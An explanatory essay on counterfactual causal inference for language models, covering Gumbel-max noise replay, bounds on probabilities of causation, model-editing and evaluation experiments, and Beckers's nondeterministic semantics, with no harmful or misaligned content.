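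Researchers can sometimes narrow the bounds by dividing the population into groups. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients that estimated a related quantity, the share of patients whose outcome depends on whether they receive the treatment. Without grouping, the bounds on this share were 0% and 23.7%. Calculating the bounds separately for groups of similar patients and averaging them lowered the upper bound to 16.8%.

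Grouping by prompt can do the same for a language model. If the 30% and 60% were averages over many requests, and the model always gave the same response to a given request in a given wording, then separate experiments on each request would determine every counterfactual. But if the rates are for a single request, with the rest of the context also fixed, the runs under each wording differ only in their noise. They can be grouped further only if somebody recorded that noise.

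### Which counterfactuals can an experiment reach?

We can answer some counterfactual questions about people from data, as in the clinic from the first section. Its doctors gave treatment 0 to the oldest 20% of patients, none of whom recovered, and treatment 1 to the other 80%. In an experiment on all patients, 40% recovered on treatment 0. Suppose we know these figures but not the equations behind them. How many of the patients who got treatment 1 would have recovered on treatment 0?

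The oldest patients contribute nothing to the 40%, so all of it must come from the other 80% of patients, half of whom must therefore be people who would recover on treatment 0. This answer is exact even though no patient took both treatments. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) note in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that this method works whenever there are only two treatments. With more than two, whether it works depends on how the variables affect one another.

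The trick stops working when the question also includes the patient's outcome. Of the patients who got treatment 1, 37.5% recovered. If 50% would have recovered on treatment 0, then between 12.5% (50 minus 37.5) and 50% of the group would have recovered on treatment 0 but did not recover on treatment 1. Dividing by the 62.5% who did not recover on treatment 1 gives each of them a probability of recovery on treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. The records and the experiment together can't narrow this range to a single number, whereas the equations in the first section gave exactly 20%.

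Shpitser and Pearl give a general procedure for deciding whether experiments can answer a counterfactual question. Given the question and a causal diagram, which maps which variables affect which, the procedure either produces a formula in terms of experimental results or shows that none exists. If X directly affects Y, no formula exists for the joint probability of Y's outcomes under two different values of X unless the researcher adds assumptions beyond the diagram. For example, if the researcher assumes that all the equations are linear, experiments settle every counterfactual. The statistician Philip Dawid had argued that scientists should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that scientists have to analyse counterfactuals to find out which are testable.

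The bounds can stay wide even when researchers do every experiment available. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) gives an example in which records alone put the share of cases where a treatment makes the difference somewhere between 0 and 0.6. Testing both the treatment and its absence guarantees only that the range will be no wider than 0.4. The paper's method for choosing experiments on a budget also lets researchers assume monotonicity, which uses up an amount of the budget that reflects how hard the assumption is to defend.

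Experimenters can physically collect samples of some counterfactuals, without calculating them from other data. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) call a distribution realizable if some sequence of actions produces samples from it. They show that more counterfactuals are realizable than most researchers had thought.

In one of their examples, auditors suspect that software for issuing speeding tickets is biased against cars of certain colours. Giving drivers differently coloured cars would be a poor test, because other road users may react to the colour and affect the driver's speed. The auditors can instead edit the footage so that a blue car looks red, which changes the software's input but not the car's real colour or speed. Each edited clip yields a sample of what the software decides about a red car when the driver was actually in a blue one.

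In another example, two programs screen the same college application, one for admission and one for a scholarship. The college can put a different name on each program's copy to observe the admission decision for one apparent race alongside the scholarship decision for another. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 pairs of screening programs trained to satisfy a fairness measure based on ordinary experiments. Nearly half still discriminated by more than the study's 5% threshold on the counterfactual measure. Programs trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always passed.

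These methods require the experimenter to know the causal diagram and to control separately what each part of the system receives. The theory also assumes that a unit can go through each mechanism at most once. A patient who takes a drug and later a placebo counts as two units, because the patient may have developed a tolerance or changed in some other unknown way.

An experimenter can therefore sample a distribution only if it doesn't require the value of the same variable under two different conditions. This applies to outcomes and to everything that leads up to them. If a patient reveals their choice of treatment before being given a different one, an experiment can record both the choice and the outcome of the treatment given. It can't also record the outcome that the patient's own choice would have produced. Holland's problem is a special case, since it requires one patient's outcome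 under both treatments.

In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove that realizable data and a causal diagram cannot determine the exact value of any counterfactual outside the realizable family. Samples of realizable counterfactuals can narrow the bounds on that value, but finding it exactly requires a further assumption about the mechanisms.

### Is a language model a better subject than a patient?

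The rule that a unit goes through a mechanism only once applies better to drugs than to software. In the speeding example, the auditors can run the same clip through the software twice, once with a blue car and once with a red one. If the software uses no randomness, they will see both decisions for that clip.

For a language model, the answer depends on what counts as the same unit. A returning patient is treated as a new unit because the patient's hidden features may have changed. In a model's run, the noise plays the part of those hidden features. Running the model again with a different wording gives a second outcome for the same unit if somebody recorded the noise and restores it; otherwise, the second run is a new unit.

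Generating a reply doesn't change a model's weights, so a run under wording A doesn't affect a later run under wording B unless text from the first run is in the context. Holland's assumption of causal transience therefore holds without any waiting period. It can fail for a product built around the model, such as a chatbot that stores facts about its users or an agent that edits files. An experimenter then has to restore the stored facts and files to their original state before the second run.

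A model's weights also don't degrade with age, so someone who has kept the file can run the same network years later. This gives the model a kind of temporal stability that no animal has. Customers of a commercial service can't count on rerunning the same model, because the company may withdraw it or replace it without changing the name. Some services also put the current date in the context, so a faithful rerun has to use the original date.

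The most obvious difference between a model and a laboratory mouse is that a model's weights can be copied exactly. A researcher can run thousands of copies side by side, half with wording A and half with wording B, which makes it easy to measure the 30% and 60% refusal rates very precisely. But this doesn't narrow the range from 0.43 to 0.86, because copies with fresh noise are different runs. Exact copies satisfy unit homogeneity only at temperature zero, and even then only in theory.

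A doctor can't record everything about a patient that affects recovery, and doesn't even know what to record. Whoever operates a model can in principle save everything its reply depends on: the weights, context, settings and noise, plus some hardware and software details that a later section covers. But an outside user usually sees only part of the context, and may not know which model produced the reply.

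The operator can also repeat the run without changing anything, a check that has no equivalent in medicine. If the output differs from the original, the record is missing some part of the state that matters. A match is good evidence that nothing is missing, but not proof, because something unrecorded might affect the reply only under wording B.

When a model's run involves the outside world, its counterfactuals raise the same difficulties as those about people and animals. An agent may read a web page that has since changed, or write to a person who would have answered a different message differently. Restoring the model doesn't restore the page or the person, and the question of what the person would have written is a counterfactual about a human being.

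Chance in the sampler is the only remaining obstacle for a model when its weights never change and nobody else is involved. If a researcher knows that the sampler uses a single shared threshold, the range from 0.43 to 0.86 narrows to 0.43. With a record of u as well, the researcher can answer yes or no.

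## How can one run of a model be replayed with only one thing changed?

Replaying a run is easy at temperature zero, because there is no noise to restore. You can send the model a different prompt and read what it would have said. In the cleaning products example, mentioning the safety poster lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.8 to 0.4. At temperature zero, the model therefore refuses the original prompt and answers the one that mentions the poster, so two runs are enough to establish that mentioning it would have changed the reply.

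We can't draw conclusions about a run that happened at temperature 1 from those two runs. They show which reply is more likely with each wording, but the user may have received the less likely one. One in five users who sent the original prompt at temperature 1 would have got an answer, and a rerun at temperature zero would wrongly suggest that they got a refusal. Chatbots usually sample, and Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse without sampling. Temperature zero also isn't perfectly repeatable in practice. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that feeding a model the same text again can give slightly different logits.

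To replay a sampled run, we have to restore the noise and know the sampler's rule for turning that noise into a token. Most researchers have used the Gumbel-max sampler.

### The Gumbel-max sampler

For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into g = −log(−log u). Numbers made this way follow the Gumbel distribution, and about nine in ten of them lie between −1.1 and 3. The sampler then picks the token with the largest sum of log-probability and noise:

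T = argmax over v of (log p_v + g_v).

This picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The token with the largest sum is also the one with the smallest value of (−log u) / p. That value behaves like a random waiting time, and doubling a token's probability halves its average wait. The sampler picks the token with the shortest wait, so it picks a token with a probability of 0.5 half the time.

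The formula also covers temperature zero. Dividing every logit by the temperature τ and then adding the noise g picks the same token as adding τ times g to the original logits. Temperature therefore controls the size of the noise, and at zero the logits alone determine the token.

### A choice between three tokens

Suppose a model can write token A, B or C next, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and in one run it wrote A. Changing an earlier word would have made the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Which token would this run have produced with that change?

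If somebody recorded the noise, we only need to add it to the new log-probabilities.

| Token | Recorded noise | Sum with original probabilities | Sum with new probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.69 + 0.9 = 0.21 | −1.20 + 0.9 = −0.30 |
| B | 0.6 | −1.20 + 0.6 = −0.60 | −0.69 + 0.6 = −0.09 |
| C | −0.2 | −1.61 − 0.2 = −1.81 | −1.61 − 0.2 = −1.81 |

After the change, B has the largest sum instead of A, so this run would have produced B. If B's noise had been 0.2, its new sum would have been −0.49 and the run would still have produced A.

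If nobody recorded the noise, we know only that it led the sampler to pick A. The answer is then a set of probabilities that depends on the sampler. The simplest alternative to Gumbel-max lists the tokens, gives each an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a single random number u.

| Sampler | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| List in the order A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
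| List in the order B, C, A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Fresh draw, ignoring the original run | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the list is in the order A, B, C, the original choice of A means u was below 0.5. After the change, A covers the line from 0 to 0.3 and B from 0.3 to 0.8, so three fifths of the possible values of u still give A and the rest give B. If the order is B, C, A, the original choice of A means u was at least 0.5. After the change, C covers 0.5 to 0.7 and A covers everything above that, so the runs that no longer give A give C instead.

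With Gumbel-max, any noise that produces A after the change would also have produced it before, because A's probability fell relative to both B's and C's. The 30% of runs that produce A with the new probabilities are therefore all among the 50% that produced it with the old ones, so the first number is 30/50, or 0.60. Integrating over the noise splits the remaining 0.40 into 1/3 for B and 1/15 for C.

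The first three samplers all keep A 60% of the time but differ in what they replace it with otherwise. As with the two samplers in the cleaning products example, you can't tell from the outputs alone which one a model is using.

### Counterfactual stability

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the argument for preferring Gumbel-max to a list. Oberst and Sontag were checking computer-generated treatment policies for sepsis and wanted to know what would have happened to individual patients in a simulation. In one example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second outcome happened. A different action would change the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A sampler with the list in its natural order gives the third outcome for that action, even though the action makes the third outcome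 less likely and the second no less likely than before. Swapping the last two items on the list changes the answer to the fourth outcome.

Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition called counterfactual stability, which rules out the first of these answers. If outcome i happened, the counterfactual outcome cannot be some other outcome j whenever

p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j,

where p is the original probability and p′ the new one. So an outcome can replace the one that happened only if its probability rose by a larger factor, or fell by a smaller one. Gumbel-max always satisfies this. The noise stays the same, so j can overtake i only if its log-probability has gained on i's. With two outcomes, stability implies the monotonicity assumption from the previous section. A Gumbel-max sampler that chose between refusing and complying in a single token would therefore give the answer 0.43 there.

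*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) argues that stability is not always appropriate and can permit the kind of answer it seems designed to exclude. In its example, a patient's outcome is bad, better or best, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged. Stability therefore allows the conclusion that an untreated patient whose outcome was "better" would have had a bad outcome if treated, even though doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off.

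Similarly, in the three-token example, C has a probability of 0.2 before and after the change, but Gumbel-max gives a 7% chance that a run that produced A would have produced C instead. C's total stays at 0.2 because as many runs switch from C to B as from A to C.

Stability also doesn't settle which rule to use. Both lists in the table satisfy it for this change, as would any rule that gave C a chance between 0 and 0.4. Haugh and Singal show that Gumbel-max is not the only rule that satisfies stability in general. They prefer to calculate the lowest and highest answers that any rule consistent with the data could give. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) instead train a rule to produce low-variance estimates.

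Ravfogel and colleagues offer another defence of Gumbel-max. Suppose a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to every token's logit and picks the token with the largest sum. If there are more than two tokens, a theorem shows that the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution for the sampler to choose each token with the probability the model assigns it. The theorem applies only to samplers that add noise to scores. That premise comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of how people choose, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe relying on it as an appeal to precedent.

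For a patient, any such rule is a guess about biology, but whoever runs a language model can look up what its sampler's code does. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the default sampler in PyTorch, a popular neural network library, implements Gumbel-max. If a run used that sampler, the Gumbel-max answer is what the program would have computed, even if it looks odd. Haugh and Singal's objection therefore matters mainly for runs whose sampler worked differently or is unknown. The next section covers a further dispute about whether a sampler's rule should count for anything in a claim about the model.

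### Saving the noise

A full record of the noise would be very large. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and Gumbel-max uses a random number for every token in the vocabulary each time it picks one, so a 100-token reply uses about 12.8 million numbers. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the random number generator's state at each step, which takes 16 integers in PyTorch, and regenerate the noise when they need it.

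Their algorithm starts from the original reply, the saved states and an edit at some step i.

1. Copy the original text up to the edit.
2. Insert the edit.
3. At each later step, load the saved state and regenerate that step's noise. Run the network on the edited text to get new probabilities, and pick the token with the largest sum of log-probability and noise.
4. Stop when the end token wins.

Tutorial slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems illustrate this kind of replay with a chatbot that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "green" and reuse the saved noise, the model still produces "It is the color of the". At the next step, the noise favours "sea", but the network now gives most of the probability to "trees", so the model outputs "trees". The noise can determine which of several similarly likely tokens the model selects,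 but it rarely leads to a token that the new text has made very unlikely.

Many samplers choose only from the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling), or from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total (top-p sampling). The algorithm still works with these samplers, but it no longer guarantees stability, because a change can push the original token out of the permitted group even if that token hasn't become less likely relative to the tokens that remain.

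### Inferring the noise from a finished text

Often nobody has saved the states, but Ravfogel and colleagues' method can work backwards from the text using only the model, its settings and the prompt. At each position, it randomly draws a set of noise values from those that would have produced the observed token.

1. Draw the winning sum. If the scores are log-probabilities, the largest sum follows the standard Gumbel distribution, whichever token it belongs to.
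2. For every other token, draw a sum from that token's own distribution, keeping it below the winning sum.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its sum. The remainder is its noise.

The researcher then adds this noise to the new log-probabilities, as in an ordinary replay. In the three-token example, inferring the noise many times would give A in about 60% of the replays, B in 33% and C in 7%. A single replay with inferred noise is therefore one sample from several possible answers, whereas a replay with saved noise gives the answer for that run. If the replay runs longer than the original text, the text provides no evidence about the noise for the extra tokens, so the researcher draws fresh noise for them.

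The same procedure works on text the model never wrote, as long as the model gives every token in it a nonzero probability. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this to generate variations on student writing. It finds noise that would have led a model to produce a reference text, then reuses that noise with a modified prompt. A setting controls how similar the output is to the reference. This is useful for editing, but if a student wrote the reference, the output isn't a counterfactual about an actual run of the model, because no run produced the reference.

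### Keeping the noise in step with the words

If only the prompt changes and the model writes its reply again from the beginning, reusing the seed can be enough. The sampler draws noise only for the tokens it generates, so the first token of the new reply gets the same noise as the first token of the old reply, however long the new prompt is. When the edit is inside the reply, the rerun starts at a later token and reusing the seed doesn't work, as the first section explained.

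Saving the generator's state at each step solves that problem, but an edit that changes the number of tokens creates another. Suppose we change "blue" to "sky blue" in "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea", and this adds one token. If the noise is tied to positions counted from the start of the reply, every later token moves one place along and gets the noise originally used for the token after it. Where the full stop should now come, the noise favours "It", and where "It" should come, the noise favours "is". Stability can't preserve the old wording, because it protects only the token originally sampled at each position.

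Chatzi and colleagues' equations avoid this problem at the point of the edit. They replace all the text up to step i with new text of any length, then continue with the noise from step i + 1. The full stop after "sky blue" therefore gets the same noise that the full stop after "blue" had in the original run.

But the noise can become misaligned with the text again later in the replay. If the model writes "she" where it originally wrote a two-token name, the noise for everything after that is off by one token. The rest of the replay is still exactly what the sampler would have produced with the same noise at each step, but it is much less likely to resemble the original, and a reader could mistake the difference for an effect of the edit's meaning. A researcher could try to realign the noise by matching words, but a rewritten sentence often has no word that clearly corresponds to a given word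 in the original.

### A captain, 4,000 edits and a fictional census

The first experiments with these methods on language models date from 2024 and used small models, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about current chatbots. Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a fantasy story about a captain. It wrote about Captain Lyra, who searches for the Golden Isle and finds its treasure, but sees the island fade away as she touches the gold.

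The researchers then changed Lyra's name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the story differed from the original after a few words and became a tale about a goddess and eternal youth. With the original noise, the story matched the original for another sentence and a half, up to "After a lifetime of searching". Then Maeve reached the island, wished for her lost love to return, and got her wish.

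Changing a name turned a sad ending into a happy one, which Chatzi and colleagues attribute to the model's probabilities being sensitive to small edits. That must be part of the explanation, because with the same noise and the same probabilities the story would have been identical. Some of the later differences may also arise because the same noise no longer applies to matching positions in the two texts. "Lyra finally spotted the island" became "she finally spotted its shimmering shores", and from there on the texts may no longer match token for token. Among the other edits, deleting the word "trusty" from the description of Lyra's ship changed only the story's last few words, while renaming the ship introduced a rival captain who defeated her.

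A larger test used replies to 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. The researchers made two edited versions of each reply, one with a random token replaced in the first half and one with a random token replaced in the second, which gave 4,000 edited texts for each setting. The model then rewrote the text after the edit, with either fresh noise or the original noise. The researchers compared the result with the original remainder by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The original noise produced texts closer to the originals on average, for both Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and across the temperatures tested. The same was true with top-k and top-p sampling. On Llama, the researchers also tried a list sampler, which kept the texts closer to the originals than fresh noise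 did, but not as close as Gumbel-max did.

This confirms that restoring the noise preserves much of the original text, but it can't show that Gumbel-max gives the right counterfactuals. We already expect greater similarity from stability, and nobody has an independent record of what the model would have written.

The third experiment used replay to look for bias. The models invented census records, listing each person's age, sex, race, occupation, income and so on in a fixed order. Discarding records with zero income left 114 fictional people from Llama and 158 from Ministral. The researchers then changed a person's sex or race and had the model write the rest of the record with the original noise.

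In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income. But when the researchers changed men to women, most of the incomes stayed the same or fell, and when they changed women to men, most stayed the same or rose. This was true of both the direct effect of sex, measured by keeping fixed all the details through which sex could affect income, and the total effect, measured by letting the model rewrite those details. The total effect varied more. In Ministral's records, Asian Americans would have had less education on average if they had been of any other race, while Native Americans and Pacific Islanders would have had more.

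Anyone who looked only at the original records would have missed the effect of sex, because the medians were equal. An ordinary experiment with fresh noise could also have found an average effect. Replay also compares each record with its replayed version, which shows how many records would have changed and by how much. The effect sizes are rough because there were so few fictional people.

### Changing the model instead of the text

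The deliberate change can also be to the model itself. Ravfogel and colleagues did this, keeping the prompt and noise the same, to test whether methods for altering one aspect of a model's behaviour also change other aspects.

One of these methods, MEMIT, rewrites a fact by adjusting some of the model's weights. The researchers used it to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, and the koala's home from Australia to New Zealand in another. They also tested steering, which shifts a model's activations towards some property, such as honesty or female-sounding biographies, and instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions. They couldn't get MEMIT's edits to work on Llama 3 8B, so the Llama results cover only steering and instruction tuning.

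For each altered model, the original model continued 500 five-word openings from Wikipedia for up to 25 tokens each. The researchers inferred the noise behind each continuation and replayed it in the altered model. The openings were unrelated to the edits, so a perfectly targeted edit would have left nearly all the continuations unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10% to 15%, and the other methods changed the text more. After instruction tuning, for example, a text about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about a squash player.

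An edit distance of 10% can come from changes to a few continuations while most stay the same. Ravfogel and colleagues print ten random pairs of continuations for the two MEMIT edits, and in eight pairs the two continuations are identical. In one of the others, the text describes a species as "native to south-eastern Mexico" before the koala edit and places it in Switzerland and Italy afterward. The edit may have affected statements about where animals live more generally, but one example is weak evidence. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single early change can alter everything that follows. Edit distance therefore measures how much the final text differs from the original, not how many separate things the edit disturbed.

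The researchers then looked at 75 sentences the original GPT2-XL had written about the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, the museum was in Rome in 54.6% of the replays and still in Paris in 45.4%. Other details often changed too. In one replay, the Louvre's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope. Ravfogel and colleagues say that such changes could be side effects of the edit or reflect associations the model already had between Rome and other subjects.

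### Comparing two models with the same noise

Corvelo Benz and colleagues replaced the model and kept the prompts and the noise the same, so that no model would have better luck than another. If two of the models are copies of each other, they give identical replies when they share the noise, but with separate noise it could take many questions to show that they are equally good.

Suppose that one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and another 60% of the time. With separate noise, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the worse one is, so their scores differ in only 10% of runs, and the variance falls to 0.09. The average difference is 10 percentage points either way, but the researcher needs only a fifth as many runs to measure it equally well. In general,

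variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of the scores under shared noise.

Sharing noise helps whenever the models tend to succeed and fail together. On college computer science questions, it let the researchers compare Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters just as accurately with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

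Shared noise doesn't change a model's average score, but it can change how often one model beats another. In the example, the models are right 70% and 60% of the time. With separate noise, the better model is right while the other is wrong in 28% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.4), and the reverse happens in 18% (0.6 × 0.3). With shared noise, the figures are 10% and zero. The difference is 10 percentage points in both cases, but with three or more models, sharing noise can change their ranking by average win rate.

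Sharing the noise changed the ranking in an experiment with six Llama models, in which GPT-4o judged replies to 500 questions, with ten seeds for each. With separate noise, Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the uncompressed model came first alone, with 36.7% against 35.6%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that apparent advantages in existing rankings may partly reflect the randomness of generation.

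Both sets of win rates are valid. An average score depends only on each model's own probabilities, so an ordinary experiment can measure it. A win rate also depends on how the coupling pairs one model's replies with the other's. Separate noise is suitable for finding out which of two replies a user would prefer when the models run independently, while shared noise is suitable for finding out what a new version of a model would have changed in particular runs. Shared noise also requires the models to have the same vocabulary, because the noise belongs to individual tokens.

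### The same words or the same action?

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that models that act as agents pose a problem for all of these methods. In its example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. We want to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Noise that favoured the token "2" in the woods favours it again in the jungle, so the replay makes the agent more likely to face the lion because it hid from the bear.

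If the two situations offer different numbers of options, inferring the noise from the agent's choice leaves it undefined for the extra options. Pona and colleagues had to set those missing values to zero to make a comparison possible.

Their alternative keeps the type of action fixed instead of the token. It assigns the observed action to a category, such as cautious or courageous, using human labels, a trained classifier or another language model. It then infers the noise behind that category and uses the noise to find a category for the new situation. The new action is drawn from the model's usual options, favoring those that fit the new category. The method needs samples from the model but no access to its weights.

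Pona and colleagues compared token-level replay with their own method on 250 short biographies, after steering GPT2-XL towards writing about women. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with their method. In a second test, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment and checked whether the continuation expressed the same emotion. On GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 32% of cases with token-level replay and 2% with their method. On Llama 3.2 1B, it changed in 37% and 5%. The gap was smaller when another language model generated the categories. In the Reddit test on Llama, for example, the category changed in 67% of cases with token-level replay and 41% with their method.

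These scores measure how often the category stays the same, which is what the method is designed to achieve. They don't show that the agent would have acted that way. If the program picked option 2 by adding noise to the token "2", and the same noise would have picked "2" in front of the lion, that run would have ended with the agent facing the lion. The probabilities that the network gives to the options in the jungle already include any general tendency towards caution. Pona and colleagues answer a different question, about what an agent that had shown itself to be cautious would do elsewhere. That question may be more useful for assigning blame or simulating people, but the answer depends on the choice of categories as well as on the model.

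A real agent also gets responses from its surroundings, and the noise in those responses is not in the model's records. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) deals with an agent that turns a user's request into actions on an outside system, receives feedback and writes a report. The agent samples with Gumbel-max, so the noise behind its actions and report is known and can be reused in a replay with a different request. The noise in the outside system has to be estimated from the original actions and feedback. A simulator then uses that estimate to work out what feedback the new actions would have received. The replay produces the new actions from known noise, but the new report is only as reliable as the simulator and the noise estimate.

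## Is there a fact about what a random sampler would have chosen?

A replay keeps the original random numbers, on the assumption that they are part of what happened in the run. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (preprint 2025, conference version 2026), Sander Beckers rejects replay as a general account of what a model would have said. Beckers regards a language model as a set of probabilities, one for each possible reply to each prompt, and the code that draws from them as an implementation detail.

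To find out what the model might have said to a different prompt, you therefore run that prompt. Suppose the model refused the question about cleaning products, and you want to know what would have happened if the user had mentioned the safety poster. The answer is the 40% refusal rate that an experiment would find, and the original refusal adds no information. Replay, with the sampler that always considers "Sorry" first, instead gave a 50% chance that the same run would still have ended in refusal, or zero if u was recorded as 0.7.

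Beckers calls this rule the simple semantics. A semantics is an account of what makes a statement true. Both sides accept the rule at temperature zero but disagree about it at all other temperatures.

### Causal models with chance built in

In Pearl's structural causal models, the equations are deterministic and all the chance comes from unobserved noise. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, had already proposed an alternative in which the same causes can have more than one possible effect. In the simplified version for language models, a nondeterministic causal model consists of

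- a set of variables,
- a graph without loops, in which arrows run to each variable from its direct causes, called its parents, and
- a probability distribution that multiplies together each variable's probability given its parents, P(V) = Π P(X | parents of X).

Under the rule for counterfactuals, a variable keeps its actual value if all of its parents keep theirs. If any parent changes, the variable gets its ordinary probabilities, as if nobody had observed anything.

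Suppose you bet tails on a coin and it lands heads. If you had bet heads, you would have won, even if the toss was truly random. Your bet is not a cause of how the coin lands, so under the rule it still lands heads. But if you had thrown the coin harder, you would have changed one of the causes of the result, so the chance of heads would be back to one half.

For a language model, the variables are the prompt, the tokens and the finished reply. Each new token has a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. Beckers proves that if the new prompt x differs from the actual prompt x′, then

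P(y_x | x′, y′) = P(y | x).

The left side is the probability that the reply would have been y with prompt x, given that the prompt was x′ and the reply was y′. The right side is the model's ordinary probability of replying y to x. The proof relies on every token in the reply having the whole prompt among its parents. If x differs from x′ by even a comma, every token in the reply has a changed parent, so every token gets its ordinary probabilities. If the prompts are identical, the first token's parents are unchanged, so it stays the same, and so does each token after it.

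Applied to an edit inside the reply, the same rule keeps everything before the edit and draws everything after it afresh, which is resampling.

The theorem doesn't hold for every random process. The sepsis simulation in the previous section is a Markov decision process, in which a patient's next state depends only on the current state and treatment. Suppose a different treatment on Monday would have left the patient in the same state on Tuesday. If Tuesday's treatment is also the same, nothing that Wednesday's state depends on has changed, so Wednesday's state would be the one that actually occurred, and what happened to this patient is relevant to the counterfactual. This can't happen when a language model's prompt is changed, because the model computes every token from the whole context, which includes the prompt.

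### One number, three meanings

For a complete prompt, association and intervention already give the same probability, because the prompt is the model's only input besides the noise. The theorem shows that the counterfactual probability is also the same, so all three rungs give 40%. Beckers describes this as a particularly strong collapse of the causal hierarchy.

Observed and experimental refusal rates match only for complete prompts. They differ for a single feature, such as rudeness in the invented company log.

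Beckers also stresses that the three probabilities are equal in value but differ in meaning (they have the same extension but different intensions). The 40% can be the share of logged runs with this prompt that ended in refusal, the share of refusals in an experiment that sets this prompt, or the chance that a run with another prompt might have ended in refusal had it been given this one.

None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem, which is about deterministic models with hidden noise. Under such models, the run in the third section that complied under wording A could have had anywhere from a 0.43 to a 0.86 chance of refusal under wording B. Beckers's nondeterministic model gives a single answer, 0.60, which is the ordinary refusal rate under B. This precision comes from a decision about what the question means, not from new evidence about the run.

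### Tuesday's seed and Wednesday's

Beckers considers a more literal reading, in which the model includes the machinery that produces its random numbers. Almost all computers are deterministic, so a pseudo-random number generator needs a seed, which could come from the clock. Suppose a model with a clock-based seed answered a prompt on Tuesday. We can then ask what it would most likely have said to a different prompt, and what it would most likely have said to that prompt if the day had been Wednesday.

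On the literal reading, the two questions can have different answers. Tuesday's seed might give u = 0.7 and an answer to the prompt with the poster, while Wednesday's gives u = 0.3 and a refusal. Beckers thinks the day is clearly irrelevant to what the model would have said, so the literal reading is useful only for one exact implementation. In programs that make random choices, computer scientists usually avoid this problem by treating the probabilities as basic and ignoring how the machine draws from them.

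The example is convincing for a question about the model in general, but less convincing for a question about the particular run that took place on Tuesday. Whether a different ticket would have won Tuesday's lottery depends on the numbers drawn that day, regardless of what was drawn on Wednesday.

But a clock-based seed creates another problem for replay. Typing a sentence about a safety poster takes several seconds, so the user would have sent the longer prompt later and gotten a different seed. Replaying the run with the old seed shows what the program would have done with the new prompt at the old time, which may not be what would have happened if the user had typed more. This problem doesn't arise if the seed doesn't depend on the prompt or on when it arrives.

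### Does a recorded run have a definite answer?

The most direct reply to Beckers is that deployed software uses particular pseudo-random numbers, so a recorded run has a definite continuation under its own sampler, whatever the model's designers intended. Beckers accepts that if the sampler's rule and the noise are both known, each counterfactual reply has a probability of either 0 or 1. But Beckers objects that this is impossible in practice, because a language model does not store the steps of its computation. The network does not store them, but the program around it can save the random number generator's state, as Chatzi and colleagues' program does.

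Beckers's own rule gives the same answer as a replay if we add the noise to the nondeterministic model as a variable, with an arrow to each token it helps to choose. If the prompt is not one of its causes, the noise keeps its actual value when the prompt changes, just as the coin stayed on heads when the bet changed. The sampler's rule then determines every token. So the two sides can agree on how counterfactuals work and still disagree about whether the model should include the noise as a variable.

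*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes that causal models should contain only realistic variables, and argues that some nondeterministic models cannot be made deterministic by adding realistic ones. This is a serious problem for applying Pearl's approach to patients, because the "noise" in a model of a patient may not correspond to anything real. But a number that a program read from memory before picking a token is a realistic variable by any ordinary standard, even if it came from a truly random physical source. Replaying the choice requires only that number, not a deterministic universe.

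The reply is weaker when researchers install a new sampler for their study. Beckers objects that they treat the sampler as an implementation detail by assuming that replacing it leaves the model the same, but also rely on its details to decide what the model would have said.

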